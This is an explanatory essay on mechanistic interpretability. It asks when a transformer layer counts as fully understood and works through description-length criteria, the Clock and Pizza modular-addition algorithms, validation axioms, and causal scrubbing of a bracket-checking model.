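# When a neural network layer counts as fully understood

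## What a layer computes and what a full account must do

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes it through a stack of similar blocks, called layers, to produce a prediction. Almost every large language model is a transformer. Training sets the numbers inside the layers, called weights, through many small automatic corrections, so the people who build a model do not decide what any given weight is for. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out from the weights what algorithm the network runs. Most of their results explain one behaviour, one component or one family of inputs. A stricter goal is to account for everything in a single layer.

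Researchers do not agree on what a full account of a layer would have to achieve. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach some other practical goal. The second criterion is lenient, since an engineer can steer a model usefully while understanding very little of it. For a whole layer, the relevant criterion is prediction, which is hard because it must hold for arbitrary inputs.

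### Inside one layer

A transformer keeps a vector of d numbers at every token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token, and each layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream itself does no processing. Each part of a layer takes a normalised (rescaled) copy of the vector as input through one linear map and adds its output back to the stream through another. Because layers only add to the stream, multiplying an earlier part's output weights by a later part's input weights gives the earlier part's direct effect on the later one. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights.

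The attention part of the layer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work side by side. At each position a head multiplies the stream vector by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value, each d_h numbers long. It then compares the query at position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

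a_ij = softmax over j of (q_i · k_j / √d_h)

The head averages the value vectors with these weights, uses a fourth matrix, the output matrix, to map the average back to d numbers, and adds the result to the stream at position i. Elhage and colleagues point out that this computation has two cleanly separable parts. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, and the values and output matrix determine what information arrives. The softmax is the hard part to summarize, because raising one position's score lowers the weight of every other position.

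The feed-forward part (often called the MLP) then treats each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector x by a matrix W_in, applies a simple nonlinear function g to each of the d_ff resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix:

FFN(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

Each of the d_ff intermediate values is a neuron. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to read this formula as a memory, in which each column of W_in is a pattern to match and the corresponding row of W_out is what the neuron adds to the stream when the pattern appears. A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things rather than one recognisable pattern, so a list of neurons would not be a decent account of the feed-forward part.

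A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward block with many, called experts. A small component called the router picks a few experts for each token, so a full account of the layer must explain both the router's choice and what the chosen experts compute.

The size of a plain layer follows from the shapes of its matrices. A head's query, key and value matrices have d × d_h entries each, and its output matrix has d_h × d. The number of heads times d_h usually equals d, so each of these four kinds of matrix has d² weights across all heads. The feed-forward part adds two matrices with d·d_ff entries each. The total is 4d² + 2·d·d_ff, leaving aside the few biases and normalisation constants. A layer with d = 256 and d_ff = 1,024, which is small by current standards, has 262,144 + 524,288 = 786,432 weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 12.6 million bits.

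### Why the weights are not yet an account

Those 12.6 million bits determine everything the layer will ever do, and in that sense a researcher who holds the weights already has a complete and exact description. Elhage and colleagues compare this researcher to a programmer who has a compiled binary but no source code. The programmer can run the program and inspect every byte, but the bytes do not show what the program is doing or why. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of neuron-by-neuron descriptions in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Such a description is accurate, but it is far longer than necessary and divides the network into parts that each do several jobs.

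It is easy to shorten a layer's description without explaining the layer any better. Quantisation, for example, rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. With 16 permitted values, each weight takes 4 bits instead of 16, and the example layer shrinks to about 3.1 million bits. The result is still the same table of weights, at lower precision.

The usual score for such comparisons is two-part description length, the total number of bits a sender needs to transmit a hypothesis and then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the data. For example, a string of 1,000 binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1 except in ten places takes 1,000 bits to send raw. The rule "alternate" takes perhaps 20 bits and each exception about 10 (enough to name one position in 1,000), so the two parts total roughly 120 bits. A vaguer rule would take fewer bits to state, but the receiver would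 then need more bits to recover the string.

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) studies how far trained networks compress under this kind of accounting. Its theory rests on the learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the volume of good weight settings shrinks as the tolerance ε on the loss (the network's average prediction error) tightens. To leading order, specifying a good enough setting takes about λ·log₂(1/ε) bits. If a model has two parameters and both matter, λ is 1, and a tolerance of 1/256 takes 8 bits. If one of the two has no effect, λ falls to 1/2 and the number of bits needed falls to 4. Neural networks have a lot of this kind of slack, so λ can be well below half the parameter count, which is its value when every parameter matters.

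To test the idea, Urdshals and colleagues took models from Pythia, a family of open language models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and rounded their weights to coarser and coarser grids until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over long stretches of training, the number of grid values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated λ (R² of 0.98 or better). This is good evidence that λ tracks compressibility, but weaker evidence about how short the shortest version of a network is, because the estimates of λ depend on the sampling settings and 0.5 is a loose tolerance. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is customary, a rise of 0.5 means that the model's probability for the correct next token drops by a factor of about 1.65 on (geometric) average. The compressed model also includes no description of what any part of it does.

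In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) require more of an explanation than compression. A reader must also be able to understand its parts one at a time, so that the explanation of several parts together is just the sum of the separate explanations. They call this independent additivity. Without it, the reader of a description in 1,000 parts would have to consider 499,500 pairs, and then the triples. A well-compressed file usually fails this requirement badly, because each stretch of it is meaningless without the rest.

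### Features, superposition, transcoders and ablation

Neurons may be the wrong parts, so most current work looks for features instead. A feature is a direction in the space of activations (the numbers a network computes on a given input) that corresponds to one recognisable property of the input. To find a feature for sentiment, for example, one can collect the stream vectors for many positive and many negative sentences and fit a plane that separates the two groups. The direction perpendicular to that plane is a candidate sentiment feature. It is only a candidate because, as Ferrando and colleagues stress, being able to read a property off the activations does not prove that the network uses it.

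Networks seem to hold more features than they have dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and it works as long as few features are active at once. Braun and colleagues use a standard toy model of it, x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W maps the inputs into a space with fewer dimensions than there are inputs, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. With five features in two dimensions, the directions can be spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. If one feature is active at strength 1, the output before the bias b and ReLU is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by ReLU then leaves only the active feature. But if two features with a common neighbour are both active at strength 1, the output shows only the neighbour, which was inactive. Such errors do little harm to the network's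 performance if the combination is rare enough, but they complicate a description of the network because they are also part of what the layer computes.

A transcoder is a wider network that researchers train to produce the same output as the feed-forward part from the same input, with a penalty that keeps nearly all of its units off on any given token. For the layer with d = 256, a transcoder might have 8,192 units in place of the 1,024 neurons, with about 30 active at a time. Researchers hope that this undoes superposition, so that each unit stands for one feature. A sparse autoencoder is similar, but it is trained to reproduce its own input.

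Ablation is the main way to check whether a part matters. The researcher removes or overwrites the part and sees whether the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, saves the output of one feed-forward part, and pastes it into the run on the second. If the prediction changes from Italy to France, that part carried the relevant information. The researcher can also paste in zeros, an average over many inputs, or a value from a run on a noisy input. The choice matters because zeros and noise can push the network into states it never reaches in ordinary use. Later components also sometimes compensate for the damage, so an important part can appear unimportant.

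### Four demands

Researchers word their standards differently, but four demands recur: the account should be faithful, complete, shorter than what it explains, and open to a test it could fail.

A faithful description must match the network's internal workings as well as its output. Two programs can sort a list by different methods and return identical results, so a description of one can pass every output test and still be false of the other. Braun and colleagues therefore require their components to add up to the network's actual weights as well as reproduce its behaviour. Drawing on the philosophy of science, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *Evaluating Explanations* that a valid explanation is about the model itself and not the system around it, refers to things that really exist inside the model, gives a step-by-step causal chain, and makes testable predictions. They warn that plausible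 explanations of networks have sometimes turned out to be entirely confabulated.

Completeness is separate from faithfulness, because an account can be entirely faithful to a twentieth of a layer and omit the rest. When a sparse reconstruction misses part of the activations, researchers often add an "error node" that carries whatever is missing. The network then runs exactly as before, which hides the gap. Sharkey and colleagues do not accept this as a solution, because the error node contains everything that remains unexplained.

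The weights trivially meet both of these demands, so the account must also be short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define conciseness as description length in bits, relative to a background theory. For example, "sort the list" takes a few bits for a reader who knows what sorting is and many more for one who does not. Other measures, such as the number of entities in an explanation or the length of the shortest program that generates it, can rank the same explanations in a different order.

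Sharkey and colleagues complain that the field has often treated hypotheses as conclusions. They suggest, among other tests, predicting a component's activation on new inputs, predicting the effect of an ablation before running it, and building a replacement part by hand from the explanation to see whether the network still works. Researchers can also keep an account from failing by adding exceptions to it. To guard against this, Ayonrinde and Jaburi formalise the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. They propose that the explanation should be at a local maximum of log accuracy minus complexity. With both terms in bits, this is two-part description length with the sign reversed, so a patch that handles one odd input improves the explanation only if it adds more bits of log accuracy than of complexity.

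### Shorter than what?

The demand for brevity is empty until one says what the account should be shorter than, and the literature uses at least four yardsticks.

The most lenient yardstick is a brute-force check of all inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues, 2024) starts from a proof that runs the model as a black box on every possible sequence, then uses knowledge of the model to find shorter proofs. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives a small example, a logic circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. One can verify this by trying all 256 inputs, or without trying any, by noticing that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half and that the last gate joins the two with OR. This yardstick is informative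 for small tasks, but almost any account of a language model would meet it. GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the number of possible 128-token inputs has 602 digits.

A much stricter test is whether the account is shorter than the weights. The fair comparison is with the compressed weights, because anyone can compress them without understanding the layer. Sparse dictionaries, the family that includes transcoders, tend to fail this test. The transcoder with 8,192 units has about 4.2 million weights, eight times as many as the feed-forward part it describes, and Sharkey and colleagues note that dictionaries typically have more parameters than the original model has at that layer.

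A third option is to compare the explanation's length with the number of bits of optimisation that selected the weights. Training picks one setting out of a vast number, and most of the 12.6 million bits may be accidents that made no difference to the result. ARC suggests that once an explanation is no longer than the optimisation behind the behaviour, measured in bits, there is no reason to expect a better one. By this standard, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no shorter one exists, even though it seems a poor sort of explanation.

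The last measure counts only the parts active on one input. Braun and colleagues adopt it because they think a network should not need all of its mechanisms at once. If a vector in weight space stores the fact that the sky is blue, deleting it should have no effect when the input has nothing to do with the sky. Sparse dictionaries do well on this measure. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate how many bits it takes to send GPT-2's activations at one layer, token by token. A sparse autoencoder with 25,000 units, about 65 of them active, needs 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) ≈ 1,405 bits per token, against 768 × 7 = 5,376 for the raw activations. (They also give 13,993 bits for a code with one dictionary entry per possible context, but their own formula yields about 2,006, which is still worse than the sparse code.) The sparse code is approximate, capturing 93 per cent of the variance.

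The 1,405 bits also exclude the dictionary. Its decoder alone has 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 134 million bits at the same precision. The bits saved per token add up to that after about 34,000 tokens, so using the dictionary makes the total message much shorter when sending activations from a large corpus. But a layer's weights do not grow with the corpus, and a GPT-2 layer has only about 7.1 million of them.

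A per-input description lists what mattered on one input, while a global description holds for every input. Naming 10 active components out of 1,000 takes at most about 100 bits, but the reader must already know all 1,000 components. To predict what the layer does on a new input, the reader also needs a rule for which 10 will be active, and per-input lists don't provide one.

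## Modular addition: a one-layer model with a known algorithm

The best-known attempt to explain an entire transformer is Nanda, Chan and colleagues' *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network reads three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. At the equals sign, it gives each of the 113 possible answers a raw score, called a logit, and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

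The layer has a stream vector of 128 numbers, four attention heads, 512 ReLU neurons and no normalisation step. It has 4 × 128² + 2 × 128 × 512 = 196,608 weights. The network has only 113² = 12,769 possible input pairs, so a researcher can check any claim about it on all of them. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of the pairs for 40,000 passes, with weight decay (a constant pressure towards smaller weights). The network memorised the training pairs early but failed on the others until about pass 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. They analysed the network because of this delayed jump, which is known as grokking.

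### The algorithm, step by step

The embedding places each number on five circles, one for each of the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For frequency k, the number a becomes the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113. This point moves k/113 of a turn each time a increases by one.

The attention and feed-forward parts then add the two angles by means of school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

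sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output matrices compare the result with every candidate answer c. They hold cos(wc) and sin(wc) as fixed numbers, so this step needs only multiplication by constants and addition:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

Adding up the five frequencies, each with its own coefficient α_k, gives the logit:

logit(c) ≈ Σ α_k cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113)

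Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c equals a + b, give or take a multiple of 113.

For example, 5 + 110 is 115, or 2 modulo 113. At frequency 14, the number 5 lies 70/113 of the way round the circle, at 223.0 degrees. The number 110 lies 1,540/113 of a turn round, which is 13 full turns and 71/113, or 226.2 degrees. The cosines are −0.731 and −0.692, and the sines are −0.682 and −0.722. The first identity gives 0.506 − 0.492 = 0.014 and the second gives 0.472 + 0.528 = 1.000, which are the cosine and sine of 89.2 degrees. The number 2 lies at 28/113 of a turn, which is also 89.2 degrees, so it scores 1. The network needs no separate step to reduce 115 to 2, because numbers that differ by 113 lie at the same point on the circle.

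One frequency is not enough to single out the correct answer, 2. The answer 10 is eight places past 2, and 8 × 14 = 112, almost a full turn of 113, so 10 scores 0.998 at frequency 14. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990. With equal weight on all five waves, 2 would score 5, 10 about 1.4 and 18 about 2.6.

The products of cosines and sines are the hard part, since a layer consists mostly of additions. Attention can multiply because a head scales each value vector by a weight that itself depends on the input. From the equals sign, each head divides nearly all its attention between a and b. The query there never changes, so the score for a number depends only on that number, and as a function of the number it is close to a wave of a single frequency. With two scores, the softmax reduces to an S-shaped function of their difference, and over the relevant range this is close to a straight line. The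 weight on a is therefore roughly

0.5 + α(cos(wa) − cos(wb)) + β(sin(wa) − sin(wb))

with constants α and β for each head. This formula explains 98 to 99 per cent of the variance in each head's weights. The value vectors also carry cosines and sines, so weight times value yields the products.

Only two of the four heads supply these products, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns and nearly identical outputs, so their products cancel and they just make the embeddings larger. The feed-forward part therefore forms the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

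### The original evidence

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the algorithm in the weights. If the account is right, the matrix that maps neurons to logits should contain only a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency, ten directions in all. The part of the matrix outside those directions has less than 0.55 per cent of the matrix's norm. The neuron activations along each direction should follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), and one such term explains between 93.2 and 98.2 per cent of the variance in each direction. The formula for the logits explains 95 per cent of their variance across all inputs and answers.

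The fit is less close for individual neurons. A quadratic expression in the cosines and sines of one frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance for 433 of the 512 neurons, and less for the other 79.

The ablations tested whether the network relies on this structure. Replacing the 433 neurons with their quadratic expressions raised the loss by 3 per cent, from 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ to 2.48 × 10⁻⁷, and left the accuracy unchanged. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers. Deleting everything in the logits except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, showed the same pattern with three or four key frequencies each, though the frequencies differed.

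The account also helped to explain grokking, the sudden late improvement on unseen pairs. During training, the loss computed from the key frequencies alone began to fall well before the loss on unseen pairs did. The general algorithm was therefore forming while the network still appeared to rely on memorised answers. The improvement came later, as weight decay removed those answers.

This is strong evidence that the network adds angles, but weaker evidence that the description is complete, partly because some ablations improved performance. They removed noise that doesn't help with the task, but the layer still computes that noise, so a complete description would include it. Nanda and colleagues also left out of their account the path that carries the stream around the feed-forward part. Zeroing it left the accuracy unchanged but nearly quadrupled the loss, to 9.12 × 10⁻⁷, which they considered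 harmless because the baseline loss was so small.

By a rough count, a description of the layer becomes much longer when it includes the part that the algorithm leaves out. Naming five frequencies out of 56 takes about 22 bits (56 because k and 113 − k give the same wave), and five coefficients at 16 bits each take 80 more. A description of about 100 bits, plus the trigonometry, therefore recovers 95 per cent of the logit variance, while the layer's weights take up 3.1 million bits. But copying out the 256 weights of each of the 79 neurons that do not fit the pattern would take about 324,000 bits.

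### Testing the parts and their composition

Each of these checks compares one part of the account with one part of the network. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) argues that an account must also be accurate when its steps run one after another, because small errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs, and no two steps fail on the same input, the whole chain is wrong on every input.

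They treat both the network t and the account h as programs cut into the same number of pieces. Let Tᵢ be the first i pieces of the network run in order, and Rᵢ the remaining pieces. Let hᵢ be piece i of the account, and Hᵢ its first i pieces run in order. The translation αᵢ turns the network's activations after piece i into the terms of the account, and γᵢ turns those terms back into activations. For every i, each condition below must hold with probability at least 1 − ε when the input x is drawn at random from a chosen distribution.

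| Axiom | Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | The account, run from the input through step i, arrives at the network's internal state | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = Hᵢ(α₀(x)) |
| 2. Component equivalence | Step i alone, starting from the network's own previous state, arrives at its next state | αᵢ(Tᵢ(x)) = hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))) |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | The network's output stays the same when the account replaces its first i pieces | t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(Hᵢ(α₀(x)))) |
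| 4. Component replaceability | The output stays the same when the account replaces piece i alone | t(x) = Rᵢ(γᵢ(hᵢ(αᵢ₋₁(Tᵢ₋₁(x))))) |

Axioms 2 and 4 concern the parts, and axioms 1 and 3 concern how they compose. Palumbo and colleagues also propose two axioms about turning the account back into a network, but they state these only informally and do not test them. The strong version requires the resulting network to have exactly the original weights, while the weak version requires only the same architecture and number of weights.

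Palumbo and colleagues think the evidence for the modular addition model resembled axioms 2 and 4 but did not address the other two. They divided the model into three pieces: the embedding, the sum of angles, and the comparison with each candidate answer. The measured ε of 0.000335 is an upper confidence limit, corresponding to no mismatches in about 8,900 test pairs.

That result depends heavily on what counts as a match. The middle step outputs continuous numbers, which almost never agree exactly, so the test needs a rule for when two states are equal. Palumbo and colleagues counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on everything downstream. This lenient rule makes a test of the internal state close to another test of the output. When they instead rounded the numbers to one decimal place, ε for the middle step under axioms 1 and 2 was 1, so the account failed on essentially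 every input. Rounding is a strict test because every number in the state has to match at once, but a complete failure at one decimal place still means that the layer does not compute quite the idealised cosines and sines. Palumbo and colleagues conclude that the account does not fully capture the model's behaviour.

Palumbo and colleagues' other case has discrete states, which makes the internal tests more informative. A 2-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. They trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it classified 99.76 per cent of the test formulas correctly. By their account, the first layer gathers the two variables of each clause into one place. In the second layer, 34 of the 512 neurons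 check the formula against some of the 32 possible assignments, and the output matrices produce the output "satisfiable" if any of the 34 is strongly active.

For the first layer, the account matched the internal state on every test formula when the order of the two variables in a clause was ignored (ε of 0.0000374, against 0.849 when order counted). Replacing the layer with the account still changed the final answer on about 4 per cent of formulas. The account also omits the layer's feed-forward part, on the grounds that attention alone is enough to identify the layer's purpose. This omission is reasonable if the goal is to find the algorithm, but it leaves the description of the layer incomplete.

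Palumbo and colleagues tried two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simple one, each neuron becomes active if any assignment from a fixed list satisfies the formula. The longer one uses a decision tree for each neuron, which allows for assignments that lower its activity. The trees had an error of 0.182 on the internal state, compared with 0.309 for the lists. On the final answer, the lists did better, with an error of 0.0029 compared with 0.0128 for the trees, so a researcher who looked only at outputs would have chosen the description that is less accurate about the neurons.

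The researchers got these output figures by setting the neuron to 2 when translating "active" back into a number, although their threshold for counting it as active was 0.5. Without this amplification, the final answer changed on about 25 per cent of formulas for the trees and 13.5 per cent for the lists.

### The clock and the pizza

A network can add correctly without using the algorithm described above. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compares two one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives a and b the same fixed weight. Both networks learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. The one with ordinary attention added angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, a method the paper calls the Clock. The one with constant attention could not use attention to form the products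 that the Clock requires.

The network instead used the midpoint between the two points. On an ordinary clock face, 2 and 4 add up to 6, and their midpoint lies towards 3 o'clock, as does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 8 and 10, which add up to 18 and so also give 6, lies towards 9 o'clock, on the same line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. It can do this using absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues call this method the Pizza because the regions around the lines look like slices.

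The method breaks down for pairs on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre itself, which lies on every line. In the formula for the logits, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

logit(c) ∝ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

Confidence in the right answer should depend on the difference a − b if a network uses the Pizza algorithm, but not if it uses the Clock. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 (confidence depends only on the difference) to 1 (the difference is irrelevant). The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85. They also reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to a single circle. The Pizza formula then explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

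"The Clock and the Pizza" reports that networks with a mix of constant and ordinary attention switch fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the share of ordinary attention rises. Wider networks need a larger share before they switch. At intermediate shares, some networks may use the Clock on certain circles and the Pizza on others.

Many of the trained networks did neither. Among networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34 per cent of those with one layer had clearly circular embeddings, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work. So even for the best-understood task in the field, the algorithm is known for only some of the networks that learn it, and a researcher has to establish which algorithm each network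 uses.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one method, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 7 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. The modulus 59 is prime, so the network can't use exact divisors. But a wave of frequency 15 peaks every 59/15 ≈ 3.93 numbers, so neurons at that frequency respond to roughly every fourth number, much like a test of the remainder on division by 4. Together, groups of neurons with different spacings narrow down the answer.

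Part of the evidence for the proposal is that neurons in Zhong and colleagues' own constant-attention network show this spacing, as neurons in a Clock network do. The earlier distinction still holds, because the two kinds of network multiply in different ways. The more general description covers more networks in fewer words, but it omits how each kind multiplies, which a full account of either layer would have to include.

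The Fourier description also extends beyond addition. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) study multiplication modulo 165, where multiplication by some numbers cannot be undone. Their one-layer transformer appears to sort the numbers by the factors they share with 165 and to use separate waves within each class. This result does not change the account of addition.

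### Opening the feed-forward part

In both the Clock and the Pizza accounts, researchers treated the feed-forward part as a lookup table. They knew which waves went in and which came out, and they confirmed the relation by running the neurons on every pair of numbers, but they had not explained how a few hundred ReLU neurons turn one set of waves into the other. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives an explanation for networks with constant attention, where all the nonlinear computation happens in the feed-forward part.

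In these networks the midpoint supplies waves in (a+b)/2, and the output needs waves in a+b, so the neurons have to double the frequency. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has a phase φ, an offset that says where on the circle it responds most. Leaving out the factor that depends on a − b, its activation is ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)], and it adds to the logit of answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The output phase is twice the input phase, a relation that holds in the trained weights with an R² above 0.99. The phases are also spread fairly evenly round the circle. The sum over neurons is then close to an integral:

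∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

To see why, we can substitute θ = φ + w(a+b)/2, which measures the phase from the point where the neurons are most active. The first factor becomes ReLU(cos θ), which is symmetric about zero and vanishes on half of the circle. The second becomes cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)), which splits into a cosine and a sine term in 2θ. The sine term cancels by symmetry, leaving cos(w(a+b−c)) times the integral of cos θ · cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which equals ⅔.

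A real network has a finite number of neurons, so it approximates the integral with rectangles under a curve. Each neuron's phase gives the position of its rectangle, and its weights give the width. Across all inputs, the approximation was off by only 3 to 5 per cent at the main network's four key frequencies.

To show that this account is shorter than the lookup table, Yip and colleagues used a standard from work on accuracy proofs, the amount of computation needed to check the layer's behaviour on every input. Brute force means running 3,481 pairs through matrices with 512 × 128 entries, which takes about 228 million multiplications, ignoring constant factors. They aimed for a check that reads the weights once and then takes one step per input, or about 69,000 operations, some 3,300 times fewer. Bounding the error in approximating the integral takes even fewer, on the order of 512 + 59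 steps. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles limit how much the sum can differ from the integral for any a, b and c.

The guaranteed bounds on relative error are 0.48 to 0.70, which is 11 to 16 times the actual errors of 0.03 to 0.05. A bound below 1 still shows that the integral captures something real. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their own incomplete understanding. They know that errors partly cancel where rectangles overlap in one place and leave a hole next to it, but they have no quick way to calculate by how much.

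Yip and colleagues also found an effect in the feed-forward part that the Pizza account had left out. Across all the logits of the main network, the Clock formula fitted better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86), although constant attention rules out the original Clock mechanism. They split the ReLU into a linear half and an absolute-value half, and found that the absolute-value half's contribution alone followed the Pizza formula with an R² of 0.99. The difference came from weak secondary waves at twice each neuron's main frequency. These waves add most to the right answer when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, which is where the Pizza method fails. Zhong and colleagues had seen the extra circles in the embedding but judged that they contributed little to the final predictions.

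The integral does not describe every network of this kind. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency at its input and its output. In those 100, the approximation error was below 10 per cent for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency. They did not analyse the original modulo-113 network, where attention supplies some of the products, so the integral explains that network's feed-forward part only by analogy.

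## A bracket checker, and rival explanations that pass the same test

Nanda and colleagues designed their checks for the modular addition model, so someone studying a different network would have had to invent different ones. In December 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* proposed a general procedure for turning any sufficiently precise hypothesis about a network into an experiment. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tried the procedure on a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. Its researchers had already worked out by hand how they thought the transformer did this.

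### How causal scrubbing works

The researcher writes the network as a graph of computations and the proposed explanation as another, usually much smaller graph, then lists which part of the network corresponds to each node of the explanation. Under the hypothesis, any part of the network without a counterpart is irrelevant to the behaviour.

For example, suppose a network receives three numbers and should output TRUE if the first or the second exceeds 3. The hypothesis is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two results, and C does nothing useful. If so, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. C's activation can come from any input.

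The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes all such replacements at once. For each node in the explanation, it picks a random input that gives the node the same value, then repeats the step for whatever feeds into that node. It uses any random input for parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. Each path through the network can therefore end up with a different input. The hypothesis passes if the network still performs as well as before.

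Redwood Research took replacement activations from other inputs because zeros and averages test a different claim. Setting a component to zero tests whether the network can work without it. The hypothesis is only that the component carries no relevant information about the current input. Substituting an activation from another input removes that information but keeps the usual size and spread.

The score is the share of performance recovered:

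share recovered = 1 − (loss after scrubbing − original loss) / loss with shuffled outputs

The shuffled outputs come from giving each input the network's answer to some other, randomly chosen input.

### The bracket checker

The transformer has three layers with two attention heads each, and it reads strings of up to 40 brackets. Its heads can attend to both earlier and later positions, and it gives its answer at a start marker before the first bracket. It is right on 99.99 per cent of randomly generated strings, about 26 per cent of which are balanced.

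A simple way to do the task is to keep a tally from right to left, adding one for each closing bracket and subtracting one for each opening bracket. The string is balanced if the tally ends at zero and never falls below zero. The string `())(` has two brackets of each kind, so its tally ends at zero, but the last bracket, which is counted first, takes it to −1, so the string is unbalanced.

The researchers hypothesize that the network uses proportions instead of a tally. Let pᵢ be the proportion of brackets from position i to the end that are opening brackets. The string is balanced if p₁ is exactly 0.5 and no pᵢ exceeds 0.5. For `())(`, the proportions from right to left are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, so the string is unbalanced because 1 exceeds 0.5.

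A head in the first layer computes these proportions. At each position, it spreads its attention roughly evenly over that position and everything to the right. Opening and closing brackets push its output in almost exactly opposite directions, so the average encodes the proportion. The feed-forward parts of the first two layers then turn the proportions into pass or fail results. One head in the second layer and one in the third carry the result of the count test (is p₁ 0.5?) to the start marker. The other head in the third layer carries the result of the depth test (does any pᵢ exceed 0.5?) there.

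If the string is `(())`, the hypothesis allows the count heads to receive their activations from `())(`, which has equal numbers of each bracket, and the depth head to receive its activations from `))`, whose tally never falls below zero. Both source strings are unbalanced, but the network should still output "balanced".

| Hypothesis | Loss | Performance recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no replacements | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
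| Two heads carry the count test, one carries the depth test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but the count heads also check that the first bracket opens | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Adds where the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Adds where the depth head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Adds both | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The first version of the hypothesis scored 88 per cent even though it left out a check made by the count heads. These heads separately check whether a string starts with a closing bracket, and a string that does can never balance. The researchers knew about this check from plots of what each head contributed, and adding it to the hypothesis raised the score to 93 per cent. The test penalises a misnamed feature only on inputs where the true and claimed features differ, so it has trouble detecting such mistakes,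 and it can't distinguish two features that always agree on the dataset.

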